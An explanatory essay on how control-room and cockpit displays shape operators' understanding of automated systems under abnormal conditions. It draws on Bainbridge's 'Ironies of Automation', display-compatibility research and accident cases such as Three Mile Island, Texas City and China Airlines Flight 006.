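# Operator displays and the understanding of automated systems under abnormal conditions

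## What did Bainbridge ask about operators' displays?

Automatic controllers do most of the moment-to-moment work in a power station, refinery, pipeline or airliner, holding flows, temperatures, speeds and headings at values that people have chosen. The operator supervises this automation and has to step in when it fails or meets a state it cannot handle. Operators rarely see the process itself, so they rely on readings to know about the water in a pipe or the pressure in a vessel. Their understanding of an abnormal condition (any state outside normal operation, whether or not the designers foresaw it) therefore depends a good deal on which readings the designers chose to show and how they displayed them.

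Older control rooms had large arrays of meters and gauges. According to a text from the National Academies Press, the general aim was to display everything, because nobody could know exactly what an operator would need. With computer screens, a designer could pick a few readings, combine them and draw them in almost any form, and the operator could call up the rest on demand.

Bainbridge (1983) raised two doubts about this new freedom near the end of *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper. She was a psychologist at University College London who had studied process operators since the late 1960s. The paper is mainly about what automation leaves for people to do, and displays are only a small part of it.

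### The two tasks left to the operator

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator then gets whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs. Bainbridge sorted these jobs into two kinds: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

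People are bad at monitoring. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the visual watch, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. If a computer controls the plant because it makes decisions faster and uses more variables than a person can, even an attentive person cannot check its decisions one by one as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

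An operator who takes over from automation needs manual and cognitive skills, and both fade without use. After months of only monitoring, an operator may make the process oscillate around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or their own poor control is the cause. To diagnose a fault, an operator needs to know how the process behaves, and Bainbridge thought people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. They also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator who has to take over from automation in a hurry starts with very little of it.

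A display can help with all of this by drawing attention to a deviation and supplying some of the information the operator is missing. It is less obvious whether months of using the display also build the operator's knowledge of the process, which is Bainbridge's second doubt.

### Two claims about displays

Both doubts appear in section 3.3 of the paper, on software-generated displays. Designers at the time hoped to make displays "compatible" with the operator's task and way of thinking. For example, Goodstein (1982), in *An Integrated Display Set for Process Operators*, wanted to drop the old format of one indicator per sensor and fit each display to the kind of mental work the operator was doing. Here, a compatible display matches the task so closely in form that the operator can act with little thought.

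A designer might show operators only the data relevant to one mode of operation, such as start-up, routine running or maintenance. Bainbridge advised care with such displays, because an interface that is ideal for normal conditions can "camouflage the development of abnormal ones". She made the point in one sentence, without an example, and credited it to a 1981 conference paper by Edwards on research needs in manual control.

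Elsewhere in the paper, she used the same verb for a different hazard, in which a controller compensates for a growing fault and can keep the readings steady until the fault is beyond control. The automation itself can hide the fault this way even when the screen shows every reading that matters.

Bainbridge also cited Craik's 1979 review of memory research, which found that people remember material better the more they process it for meaning. She wondered "how much the operator will learn about the structure of the process" when a display presents information so well that the operator can take it in without thinking. She added that it would be ironic if the most compatible display turned out not to be the best one to provide.

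This was speculation, not a finding. Craik's review was about human memory in general. Bainbridge applied it to control rooms herself, and she cited no experiment in which operators learned less from an easier display. In a parenthesis, she wrote that her points "speculate" about whether compatible displays also support the knowledge and thinking skills needed in abnormal conditions. She granted in the same parenthesis that a highly compatible display always supports rapid reactions and that the choice of display depends on the task, so she was not recommending displays that are hard to read.

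The two claims need separate evidence, because one can be true of a display when the other is not. A screen might show every variable that matters, yet be so easy to use that operators learn little about the process. Another might require constant mental arithmetic and still not show the one pump that is failing.

Bainbridge's paper became famous. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by early November 2016, compared with 564 for an influential 1980 paper on flight-deck automation by Wiener and Curry. He matched her predictions about fading skill, poor monitoring and sudden takeover to a series of accidents at sea, in the air and on a pipeline, and concluded that the problems she described will persist for as long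 as designers cannot guarantee systems free of anomalies. He did not take up either of her claims about displays, so the paper's fame is weak evidence that they are right.

### Three classes of event and three modes of control

Bainbridge wrote of "abnormal conditions" as one category, which is too broad for judging displays. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), which laid the theoretical foundations for a method of drawing a process's governing relations on the screen, divided events by whether they are familiar to operators and then by whether designers anticipated them. Familiar events happen often, and operators have the skills to deal with them. Unfamiliar but anticipated events are rare, so operators have little experience of them, but designers foresaw them and supplied a procedure, an automatic response or some other aid. Unanticipated events are new to operators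 and nobody foresaw them, so operators have to improvise.

More careful design cannot eliminate unanticipated events. Nuclear plant designers work from a set of representative scenarios that they judge likely or severe enough to matter, and the set may omit a dangerous one. Early reviews at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, covering 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, traced the errors behind them to situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have. Designers usually decided what a control room should show by listing events and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen pointed out that this method, by definition, cannot cover an event that nobody listed. A screen that shows only what routine running requires is even more limited, because its designer started from a list of normal tasks.

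Operators also respond in different ways. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø, described three modes of control and illustrated all three with the same instrument, a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve.

When the valve is open and the operator has to hold the flow at a set point, the operator watches the gap between the needle and the target and continuously corrects it. This is skill-based behaviour, which is smooth and automatic, and the operator usually cannot explain how it is done. Rasmussen called information used in this way a signal.

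If the valve is shut and the meter still shows some flow, the operator knows to recalibrate the meter. This is rule-based behaviour, which relies on stored if-then responses. These may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure, and the operator can usually state them. The reading now serves as a sign, a cue that selects an action, and the operator can respond without considering what it means about the physics of the pipe.

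The operator recalibrates the meter, but the needle returns to the same wrong position. With no rule left to apply, the operator has to work out what could make the meter register flow past a closed valve, and may begin to suspect a leak. This is knowledge-based behaviour, in which a person reasons from a mental model of the system, forms a plan and tests it in thought or by trial. The reading now serves as a symbol, which stands for a property of the process.

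The three steps roughly match the three classes of event. Trimming the flow is familiar, and the false reading is rarer but has a procedure. The leak is an unanticipated event only if no designer thought of it, which would be surprising for a real valve. The match also depends on experience, since experienced people often deal with unusual events by recognising them, without much analysis, and a novice may have to reason through something routine.

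In the example, the same needle served as a signal, then a sign, then a symbol, though nothing on the panel changed. Rasmussen held that the difference generally lies in the intentions and expectations of the person looking. Vicente and Rasmussen gave more weight to the form of the display, as one influence alongside the demands of the task and the operator's experience. They also argued that people prefer the easier modes even when they have the knowledge to do more. In a 1981 experiment by Hollnagel, control engineers often treated a process as though it were physically laid out the way the screen showed it. An operator can therefore recalibrate the meter a second time even if the designer has put the evidence for a leak on the screen.

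### Four outcomes that a display can affect

The question of whether a display is "good" combines at least four different results. The first is reaction speed, the time an operator takes to make a response already known to be right, such as trimming the flow at the flowmeter. The second is detection, noticing that something is wrong, such as a reading when the valve is shut. The third is diagnosis, working out what is wrong, such as concluding that there is a leak. The fourth is the knowledge an operator keeps when the display is gone, such as being able to explain how the pipe, valve and meter depend on one another.

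Operators can respond quickly when what they see is closely linked to what they should do, but someone has to choose that link in advance, and it holds for the conditions that person had in mind. In other conditions, a clear cue can lead to a quick and confident mistake. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators judged the amount of cooling water in the reactor circuit from the level in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the circuit under pressure. Vicente and Rasmussen explained that this rule worked as long as the circuit was in its usual state. Once the water reached boiling conditions and pockets of steam formed, the level no longer showed how much water there was, but the operators kept using it. Rasmussen quoted what two of them later told Congress. One said he had taken the high level to mean too much water because he was reading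 the gauge in light of the emergency procedure, which assumed the accidents that the designers had planned for. The other said they kept trying to find the right procedure when nobody had written one.

Detection, by contrast, requires only that the display show a variable the fault disturbs, and that the change stand out enough for someone to notice. The display need not indicate the cause. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. Strauch recounts that the operators there misread them for more than 17 hours. They thought the alarms came from a column separation, a break in the flow of oil caused by the rise and fall of the terrain, and they followed the procedure for that, which was to increase the pressure. They ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and pushed more oil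 out through the rupture. Over 800,000 gallons spilled. Faster or louder alarms would have made no difference, since the operators knew within minutes that something was wrong.

To diagnose a fault, an operator needs evidence that separates one cause from another, and a single reading seldom provides it. A leaking valve and a faulty meter can produce the same reading. A second meter downstream, or the level in the tank that the pipe feeds, would help the operator tell them apart, provided the operator knows how the readings should agree. But Vicente and Rasmussen cautioned that making information available does not guarantee that operators will attend to it or interpret it correctly.

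In aviation, easily read displays have helped crews avoid terrain but may have made them less likely to catch some errors. Strauch credits easily read terrain displays with much of the fall in accidents where crews fly a sound aircraft into the ground. He also describes two such crashes, near Kathmandu in 1992 and later near Cali in Colombia, in aircraft whose displays showed the pilots where they were about to go. Pilots of earlier aircraft had to work this out from charts, airspeed and wind, and Strauch thinks it possible, if not likely, that crews in less automated aircraft would have caught the errors. Both accidents had several causes, including trouble understanding a controller at Kathmandu and, at Cali, a flight computer that deleted waypoints without the captain realising it, and no comparison isolates the effect of the display. The contrast is still plausible, because a terrain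 warning calls for a known response to a known danger, while the crews at Kathmandu and Cali had to work out why their own position and route no longer made sense.

Knowledge that operators retain without the display is the hardest of the four to observe, because an operator with a working screen may never have to show it. This knowledge matters when the screen fails, and just as much when the screen works but no designer planned for the event. Bainbridge worried about operators who had become highly practised with computer displays and then lost them in an emergency, and she thought it sensible to keep the main process information on directly wired instruments.

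Experiments often measure something close to this knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. In a first test of their approach, Vicente and Rasmussen had people watch a simulated heating and water-supply process for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recall the final values of its variables and say what state the system was in. Accurate diagnosis correlated with accurate memory for the functional variables, the higher-order quantities that describe what the process is doing, but had no significant relation to memory for the physical variables. So an operator can remember readings well and still not know what is wrong. However, the experiment tested memory for only the last half-minute, while Bainbridge's question is about someone who has worked with one display for months and then has to think without it.

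## What makes a display fast to act on?

An operator who knows the right response still has to notice the signal, recognise it and make the right movement. Bainbridge accepted that a highly compatible display always helps with this, and laboratory work on reaction time supports her. Psychologists use "compatibility" more narrowly than she did, to mean the fit between a stimulus and its response.

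### Matching the signal to the response

People respond fastest when the signal and the response have something in common, such as position. Dassonville (1999) gave the example of pressing whichever button lights up. The task is less compatible if a light in the middle of the panel means "press right" when it is red and "press left" when it is green, because colours have no natural side. Positions can also conflict, as when a light on the right means "press left".

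Fitts and Seeger introduced the idea of stimulus-response compatibility in 1953. They paired each of three panels of lights with each of three response panels, and no panel of lights was best with all of them. People reacted fastest to each one when the response panel had a matching layout. So a designer cannot tell how quickly operators will react to a display without knowing what they have to do in response.

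Fitts and Seeger also proposed that people represent the positions of the signal and the response in the same spatial code and compare them. They suggested that if the two don't match, the person has to translate one into the other, which takes extra time. Heister, Schroeder-Heister and Ehrenstein think this is probably the best explanation of spatial compatibility.

Compatible controls commonly reduce errors as well as reaction times, according to *An Overview of Spatial Stimulus-Response (S-R) Compatibility Studies* (2022). Part of the reason is habit. Most people expect turning a knob clockwise to increase something, for example, and are more likely to make mistakes if it does the opposite. In a process plant, the errors probably matter more than the time. A few tenths of a second make little difference when a tank takes ten minutes to fill, but an operator who stops the wrong pump may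 need much longer to recover.

A display can also save the operator a step in reading. With a bare number, the operator has to remember the limits and compare the number with them. If the designer marks the acceptable range on a gauge, the operator only has to see whether the needle is inside it. A row of gauges can be checked at a glance if every needle points straight up in normal operation, because a tilted needle stands out. The needles' alignment is an emergent feature, a visual property that appears only when a person sees several readings together.

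A display's format can matter a great deal even when the data are the same, and a format that works well for an unhurried operator may not be the best one in an emergency. Coury (1992) noted that earlier studies had found large effects of format on performance, especially when the system's state was uncertain, and pointed to the advantage of choosing the format that time pressure affects least.

### Getting the operator's attention

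Even a well-matched display doesn't help an operator who is looking elsewhere. Designers use bright colours, flashing and sudden movement to draw the eye, and they use sound because people can hear it whichever way they are facing. When a reading crosses a limit, an alarm shows a light or message and usually sounds a tone.

Ice on an aircraft is easy to miss without such help. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom said they relied mainly on looking for ice. Pilots cannot see the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft, and at night they may see little of the rest. They also have to suspect ice before they look for it. The worst encounters pilots described began suddenly, and the aircraft's performance quickly got worse.

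Data that could have helped were sometimes already on board. After a commuter aircraft crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, investigators worked out the cause partly from the 96 parameters stored on its flight recorder. Bragg and colleagues wrote that none of this information was available to help the crew.

One research team proposed an interface with an "ambient strip" that would appear abruptly across the pilot's forward view to signal that something had happened. The strip could then extend around the affected reading to show the pilot where to look. Earlier research by Nikolic and Sarter had found that this kind of wide horizontal alert was the most effective in a busy, changing visual setting. Because pilots already have so much to watch, the team also tried vibration against the skin. They ran a simulator study with 24 pilots and considered the results promising.

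### Showing the condition or stating the action

Once pilots have noticed ice, they still have to work out where it is and what to do. A status display shows the condition, such as ice on the tailplane, and leaves the choice of action to the pilot. A command display shows the action to take. It should be faster because the pilot doesn't have to work out a response from the diagnosis, but the pilot also has less occasion to ask whether the response makes sense.

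In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status and command displays in a study of 27 commercial pilots. Nine pilots used a status display, nine used a command display and a baseline group of nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The location of the ice matters because the wing and the tailplane can each stall (lose lift), and the two stalls call for nearly opposite control movements.

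The researchers deliberately made the aids wrong some of the time, for an overall reliability of 70%. They also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, reported that pilots stalled 30% of the time in the baseline group, about 18% with accurate information and about 89% with inaccurate information. The last two figures combine the status and command groups.

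A rough calculation from these rates suggests that the aids caused more stalls than they prevented. If they are right 70% of the time, the average stall rate is about 39%, compared with 30% without an aid. An aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without one. This estimate assumes that the rates stay the same as reliability changes, which is doubtful because pilots might trust a more reliable aid more and then do even worse when it is wrong.

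Inaccurate information harmed performance most with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A likely reason is that pilots with a status display still had to choose an action, and in doing so could compare the reported location of the ice with how the aircraft felt. A pilot can follow a wrong command without making that comparison. With only nine pilots in each group, the comparison between the two displays is less certain than the effect of accuracy, which the researchers could observe in the same pilots.

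Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless an aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues thought a command display might be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. That advice is hard to apply to icing, where a stall is urgent and the wrong response can be fatal. It may be better to choose by how often the aid is right and whether its errors are likely in the very conditions pilots know least about.

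### When many signals arrive at once

The pilots in the icing study dealt with one main problem at a time. Control room operators may face dozens at once, and signals that are quick to act on individually can take longer to act on when many appear together.

Part of the delay occurs even when only one signal appears. Dassonville described uncertainty as a second influence on response time, besides compatibility. With more signal–response pairs, each one is less likely to come next. According to the Hick–Hyman law, the standard formula in psychology, reaction time is roughly *a* + *b* log₂ *n* when *n* signals are equally likely, where *a* and *b* are constants for the task. Doubling the number of possible signals thus adds *b* to the reaction time. Highly compatible pairings make *b* smaller, so good design reduces this added time.

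The formula does not cover cases where signals arrive faster than a person can deal with them. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and a common industrial threshold is about ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute, according to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds per alarm. At Three Mile Island, the presidential commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

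A single fault can set off many alarms. When a pump stops, the flow downstream falls, then a tank level drops and equipment that depended on the flow may overheat. Each reading crosses its own limit and sets off a correct alarm. But the alarms appear in the order the limits are crossed, and the one nearest the cause may not come first. The operator has to read the messages and work out how they are related, which is slow, knowledge-based work.

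The cues also become less effective when many alarms are active at once. A red light is easy to see on a dark panel, but when much of the panel is red, the operator has to search it. Overlapping tones are hard to tell apart, and an operator may silence them to think or talk to a colleague. Making each alarm brighter or louder would make this worse.

A display can work better when it highlights fewer things. In a 2022 experiment by Frame and colleagues, people looked for important elements in military scenes with one of two visual aids. One highlighted every person and vehicle, and the other highlighted only the most relevant elements, including less obvious ones such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid. However, someone has to decide what is relevant, which is easier for a scene the designers have already studied than for a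 fault in progress.

### Cues that depend on where the operator is looking

Another way to reduce the number of cues is to leave out those the operator does not need. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a system that tracked people's eyes and gave a cue only if they had missed something. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, acted as commanders protecting a convoy in a simulated hostile area. They supervised three computer-simulated operators, whose partly autonomous drones scanned for missiles. A commander could stop the convoy, change its route or move a drone to another area.

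The system tracked the commander's gaze on the main map display. It showed a cue (a message, a change of colour or a blinking box) only if the commander had not looked at an important change within three seconds.

Each student did one trial with the cues and one without, and about half had the cues first. The researchers scored each trial out of 100, with half the points for the convoy's remaining health and the rest for the time taken and for reporting late strikes on enemy targets. On average, scores were higher with the cues, but the improvement was clear only among students who did the trial without cues first. Students who started with the cues scored about the same in both trials.

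Practice could explain this pattern. If practice on the first trial raises a student's score about as much as the cues do, students who get the cues second improve by both amounts, while those who get them first score about the same on both trials. The average benefit of the cues could then still be real. Jei and colleagues also considered that people may use the cues better once they know the task, and they recommended a further experiment in which each person works under only one condition.

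The evidence that the cues made anyone faster is weaker. Twice in each trial, the researchers took the students away to do something else, then measured the time from their return to their first decision. For simple decisions, the median was 4 seconds without cues and 5 seconds with them. For complex decisions, it was 11 seconds without cues and 7 seconds with them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Because timing began when the students returned, these results do not measure how quickly anyone responded to a cue.

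It is also unclear how the cues raised the scores, since 88% of the students said they had not noticed them. Jei and colleagues took this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, which is an advantage because strong visual cues annoyed people or worsened their performance in some earlier studies. A few students did describe using the messages. One said that on learning a drone had been destroyed, they would check on the map whether it had been covering a critical area before deciding whether to replace it.

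The researchers recorded scores, gaze and decision times, and conducted interviews. They did not test whether the students could explain why the convoy was in trouble, or whether the cues affected what the students learned about the task. The students who began with the cues did about as well in their second trial without them, so losing the cues did no obvious harm. But they had used the cues for only one trial, and the extra practice may have made up for the loss.

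The designers had chosen in advance which changes would trigger a cue, such as the loss of a drone or a broken communication link, so an unanticipated event would have had no cue of its own. The decisions also had known answers, since the simple ones allowed only one action and the complex ones allowed several, one of which was best. A display that is fast to act on is enough when the designers have foreseen the event, the operator knows the right response and the signal identifies the event reliably, as when a convoy is about to enter missile range and the only thing to do is stop it.

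## How can an interface suited to normal operation hide a fault?

The cues in the convoy experiment covered only events that the designers had planned for. A fault can also grow for hours without affecting anything the operator is watching, which is the danger behind Bainbridge's warning about interfaces ideal for normal conditions. Accident investigators have documented several ways this can happen. A controller may compensate for a fault until it has no capacity left. The operator may have to combine readings from different screens, or may see a light that shows that a command was sent but not whether it was carried out. The operator may also rely on a backup that looks just like the system it replaced.

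### A controller that compensates until it reaches its limit

Imagine a tank that has to deliver 10 kg of water a second to the rest of a plant. An automatic controller keeps the level at its target by adjusting an inlet valve, which passes 20 kg/s when fully open and 10 kg/s at 50%, its normal position. Then a leak starts near the bottom of the tank and grows by 0.1 kg/s every minute.

After *t* minutes the leak is 0.1*t* kg/s, so the inlet has to supply 10 + 0.1*t* kg/s to hold the level. Dividing by 20 gives the valve opening, which starts at 50% and rises by half a percentage point a minute until it reaches 100% after 100 minutes. After that, the leak keeps growing while the inflow stays at its maximum of 20 kg/s. The shortfall is 0.1(*t* − 100) kg/s, so after *t* minutes the tank has lost 3(*t* − 100)² kg. Suppose the tank holds 10,000 kg at its target level and a low-level alarm sounds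 when 10% of that has gone.

| Minutes since the leak began | Leak (kg/s) | Inlet valve | Level display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% open | On target |
| 20 | 2 | 60% open | On target |
| 50 | 5 | 75% open | On target |
| 100 | 10 | 100% open | On target |
| 118 | 11.8 | 100% open | 10% low, alarm sounds |
| 158 | 15.8 | 100% open | Empty |

The level display shows a flat line for an hour and 40 minutes while 30,000 kg of water leaks away, three times as much as the tank holds. When the alarm finally sounds, the fault looks new to the operator, although the leak is already larger than the flow the tank is supposed to deliver. The operator can't compensate for the leak by opening the inlet valve, because the controller has already opened it all the way.

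A chart of the valve's position shows the same leak as a steady climb. An alarm at 60% open would sound after 20 minutes, when only about 1,200 kg had leaked, and more than an hour and a half before the low-level alarm. But the valve chart goes flat at 100%, just when the level begins to fall, so the operator needs the level chart too.

The valve chart works better in the example than it would in most plants, because demand in the example never changes. If demand varied between 8 and 12 kg/s, the valve would move between 40% and 60% without any leak, and an alarm at 60% would sound falsely. It is better to compare the flow into the tank with the flow delivered. While the level is steady, the difference between them is the leak, whatever the demand. Two meters that are each accurate to 2% could together be wrong by about 0.4 kg/s, so a leak would be detectable after roughly five minutes.

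Bainbridge suggested that automatic systems should monitor variables for unusual movement as well as control them. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because a gradual decline, though useful in a person, is hard to detect in a machine. This went against the common view that systems should degrade gracefully, as people do. In the tank, her advice could mean an alarm when the valve has drifted well beyond what current demand requires.

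An autopilot hid a developing problem in much the same way in February 1985. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people, was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. The uneven thrust turned the nose to the right and tended to lower the right wing. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder. But according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot controlled roll only with the ailerons and spoilers, movable panels on the wings. It could hold the wings roughly level for a while, but it could not correct the yaw that was causing the roll. As the aircraft slowed, the panels became less effective and the autopilot had to move them further.

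The crew were busy with the engine. The flight engineer moved its throttle, took out the checklist and tried a restart, although the aircraft was 11,000 feet above the maximum altitude for one. The captain was worried about the airspeed, which had dropped from about 254 knots to below 240. The first officer looked up from a radio call and saw that the aircraft had banked slightly to the right. To lower the nose faster, the captain disconnected the autopilot, which also removed its correction for the roll to the right. The aircraft rolled further and dived into cloud. The captain did not regain stable flight until 9,500 feet, and two people were seriously injured.

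The pilots saw the horizon line on their attitude indicators swing to vertical. The first officer thought both indicators had malfunctioned, but they were correct. Neither showed a failure flag, and the captain saw the same picture on the standby instrument. After several minutes of apparently level flight, the pilots may have thought a malfunction was more likely than the aircraft having rolled onto its side.

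The NTSB identified the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had effectively masked the approaching loss of control.

A gauge showing how much roll control the autopilot was using, and how much it had left, would have exposed the problem while the wings still looked level, but this crew might not have noticed it. The captain already had an attitude indicator in front of him, and another gauge would have competed for his attention with the engine instruments and the falling airspeed. An alert that sounded when the autopilot held a large correction for more than a few seconds would have been more likely to get his attention, since he would not have had to look for it.

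Such a gauge would probably have done little for the crew at Roselawn in 1994, where all 68 people on board died. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996) reports that a ridge of ice formed on the wing ahead of the ailerons while the aircraft was in a holding pattern. When the crew retracted the flaps, the autopilot raised the nose to keep the same rate of descent. Airflow over the right aileron then separated, and the ailerons moved faster than the autopilot could control. It disconnected, and within a quarter of a second the ailerons had deflected fully. The autopilot had not spent several minutes visibly nearing the limit of its control, as it had on the China Airlines flight.

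A week after the Roselawn crash, the NTSB recommended that pilots of these aircraft who met ice unexpectedly fly without the autopilot and monitor the forces needed to control roll. Flying by hand gives a pilot information that the screen may not show. Lee and Seppelt make a similar point about cars in *Human Factors in Automation Design*. A lane-keeping system leaves the driver with a view of the road but may remove the forces they would otherwise feel through the steering wheel.

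### Related readings on different screens

Sometimes the evidence of a fault is available, but the operator has to combine two readings to see it. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, when operators overfilled a tower during startup and the escaping liquid caused an explosion that killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) found that the control system showed the flows into and out of the unit on separate screens and did not calculate a material balance, which compares the two to work out how much liquid has built up.

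The tower was 170 feet tall and separated a liquid hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate into a light and a heavy product. Its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. That morning, the operator at the control board believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage, so he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. Liquid then flowed in for about three hours with little or none leaving.

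At 10:10 a.m., feed was entering the unit at 20,000 barrels a day. The outflow meter showed 4,100 barrels a day, although the CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving. Even using the meter's reading, a display that subtracted outflow from inflow would have shown the unit gaining 15,900 barrels a day, or about 660 an hour.

The level display showed the tower's liquid level falling while it was rising. At 11:16 a.m. it showed 93% of the transmitter's range, or less than 9 feet, when the actual level was 67 feet. By 1:04 p.m. the reading had fallen to 78%, and the actual level was 158 feet. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower heated up, so he saw nothing wrong with the reading. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded but didn't, and he took this as confirmation of the reading. A colleague could not check the level by eye because the sight glass on the tower had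 been too dirty to read for years.

A running balance would probably have exposed the problem, since it did not depend on the faulty transmitter. At first, though, the operator might have assumed that the surplus liquid was going into the pipes and heat exchangers. The night shift had already filled these, but he had read their log entry to mean that they had filled only the tower.

Near the end, a balance of liquid in and out could even have misled the operator. By 1:04 p.m. more liquid was leaving the tower than entering, so the total amount inside had started to fall. But heat was making the liquid expand, and its surface kept rising until it spilled over the top. The operator was right to open the valve at the bottom to empty the tower, but by then this also sent hot liquid through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which helped heat the liquid still inside.

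*User interfaces should empower operators* (Labs, 2005) reported that BP's own investigators proposed other changes, including a high-level alarm at the base of the column and a flow indicator on the relief line at the top. The column already had two high-level alarms at its base. One had been active since 3:09 a.m., as it often was during startups, and the other was broken. The flow indicator would have responded only once liquid reached the relief line, about six minutes before the explosion. Neither change would have shown the operator how high the liquid had climbed during the previous three hours.

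After the 1994 explosion at Milford Haven, where alarms had overwhelmed the operators, Britain's Health and Safety Executive also found that the control system showed the plant only in separate sections and calculated no material balance. In 1997 it recommended that such systems include an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of material balances, so BP had eight years to learn from Milford Haven before its own accident.

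The display was only partly to blame. The board operator said he knew that the outlet valve was shut, so he had the most important fact about the outflow. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was running three units alone. BP had estimated that running them would take about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in steady operation. His training did not cover the importance of material balance calculations. A combined display would have subtracted outflow from inflow for him, but he would still have needed the time to look at it and the knowledge to see why the difference mattered.

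### A light that shows the order and not the result

Twice in the month before the Texas City explosion, operators tried to open and close a pressure control valve from the control board, and colleagues outside could see that it did not move. Without those colleagues, the operators at the board would have known only that they had sent the commands, not whether the valve had moved.

Operators in a control room often cannot check the equipment directly. Lee and Seppelt describe paper mills where operators moved from the plant floor to a control room and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. A panel light that shows only that the control system has sent an order is a poor replacement for seeing or hearing the equipment respond.

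At Three Mile Island in 1979, an indicator light suited to normal operation hid a stuck valve. Early in the accident, a relief valve opened as designed to release pressure from the reactor's cooling circuit, then stuck open. Its light went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light was tied to the electrical supply for the solenoid that opened the valve, so it went out when the power went off, whether or not the valve had moved. Cooling water escaped for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a second valve on the same line.

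In normal operation the light would have been right almost every time, because a valve usually closes when the control system removes the power. Operators therefore had little reason to distinguish between a command to close the valve and the valve actually closing. The difference mattered only when the valve failed to close, which was also when they most needed to know its position.

A sensor on the valve itself would have exposed the fault, as would detecting flow in the discharge pipe, for example by its sound. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to indicate directly whether such valves were open. Showing the order as well is useful, because displaying "ordered closed" beside "still open" draws attention to the mismatch.

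The operators had other evidence of the leak. The discharge pipe was hot, and the pressure rose in the tank that collected the escaping water. But the valve had leaked before the accident, so the operators were used to a warm pipe, and the tank's gauge was behind the main control panel. Because the light suggested that the valve had closed, each clue was easy to miss or explain away, though both seem obvious to someone who knows that the valve was open.

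Criticism of the light itself is better supported, because stuck valves were not new. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators diagnosed the problem after about 20 minutes and closed the second valve. This suggests that operators could sometimes identify the fault without a direct indication, but it also means the industry knew about the fault two years before Three Mile Island.

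### A backup that looks like normal service

Designers often provide a backup so that a system can keep working after part of it fails. If the display looks the same before and after the backup takes over, the operator may not know that the backup is less accurate.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, in 1995 after its navigation system lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Lee and Seppelt recount that the crew followed the electronic chart for more than 24 hours without noticing the change. The chart did not show how good its data were. This was also a case of mode confusion, since the officers did not know which method the system was using.

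Dead reckoning works well for short periods, but small errors accumulate. If a current pushes a ship sideways at half a knot and the system does not account for it, the estimated position will be off by 12 nautical miles after 24 hours. The chart does not show this error, because the system plots the estimated position and not the real one. If an autopilot steers by the same estimate, and there is no independent position to check it against, the ship's symbol will stay on the planned route while the ship drifts away from it.

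The chart could have shown the source of the position and the time since the last satellite fix. Better still, it could have drawn a circle showing where the ship might be and enlarged it as the error accumulated. In the example above, the circle would have a radius of 12 nautical miles after a day. A brief loss of signal would barely change the circle, so officers would not learn to ignore it as they might an alarm that sounded at every interruption.

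This criticism relies little on hindsight, because the designers had built a backup for the loss of the satellite signal and so must have foreseen it. They also knew that dead reckoning becomes less accurate with time. The satellite receiver showed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small characters, but that was little help to officers who were watching the chart.

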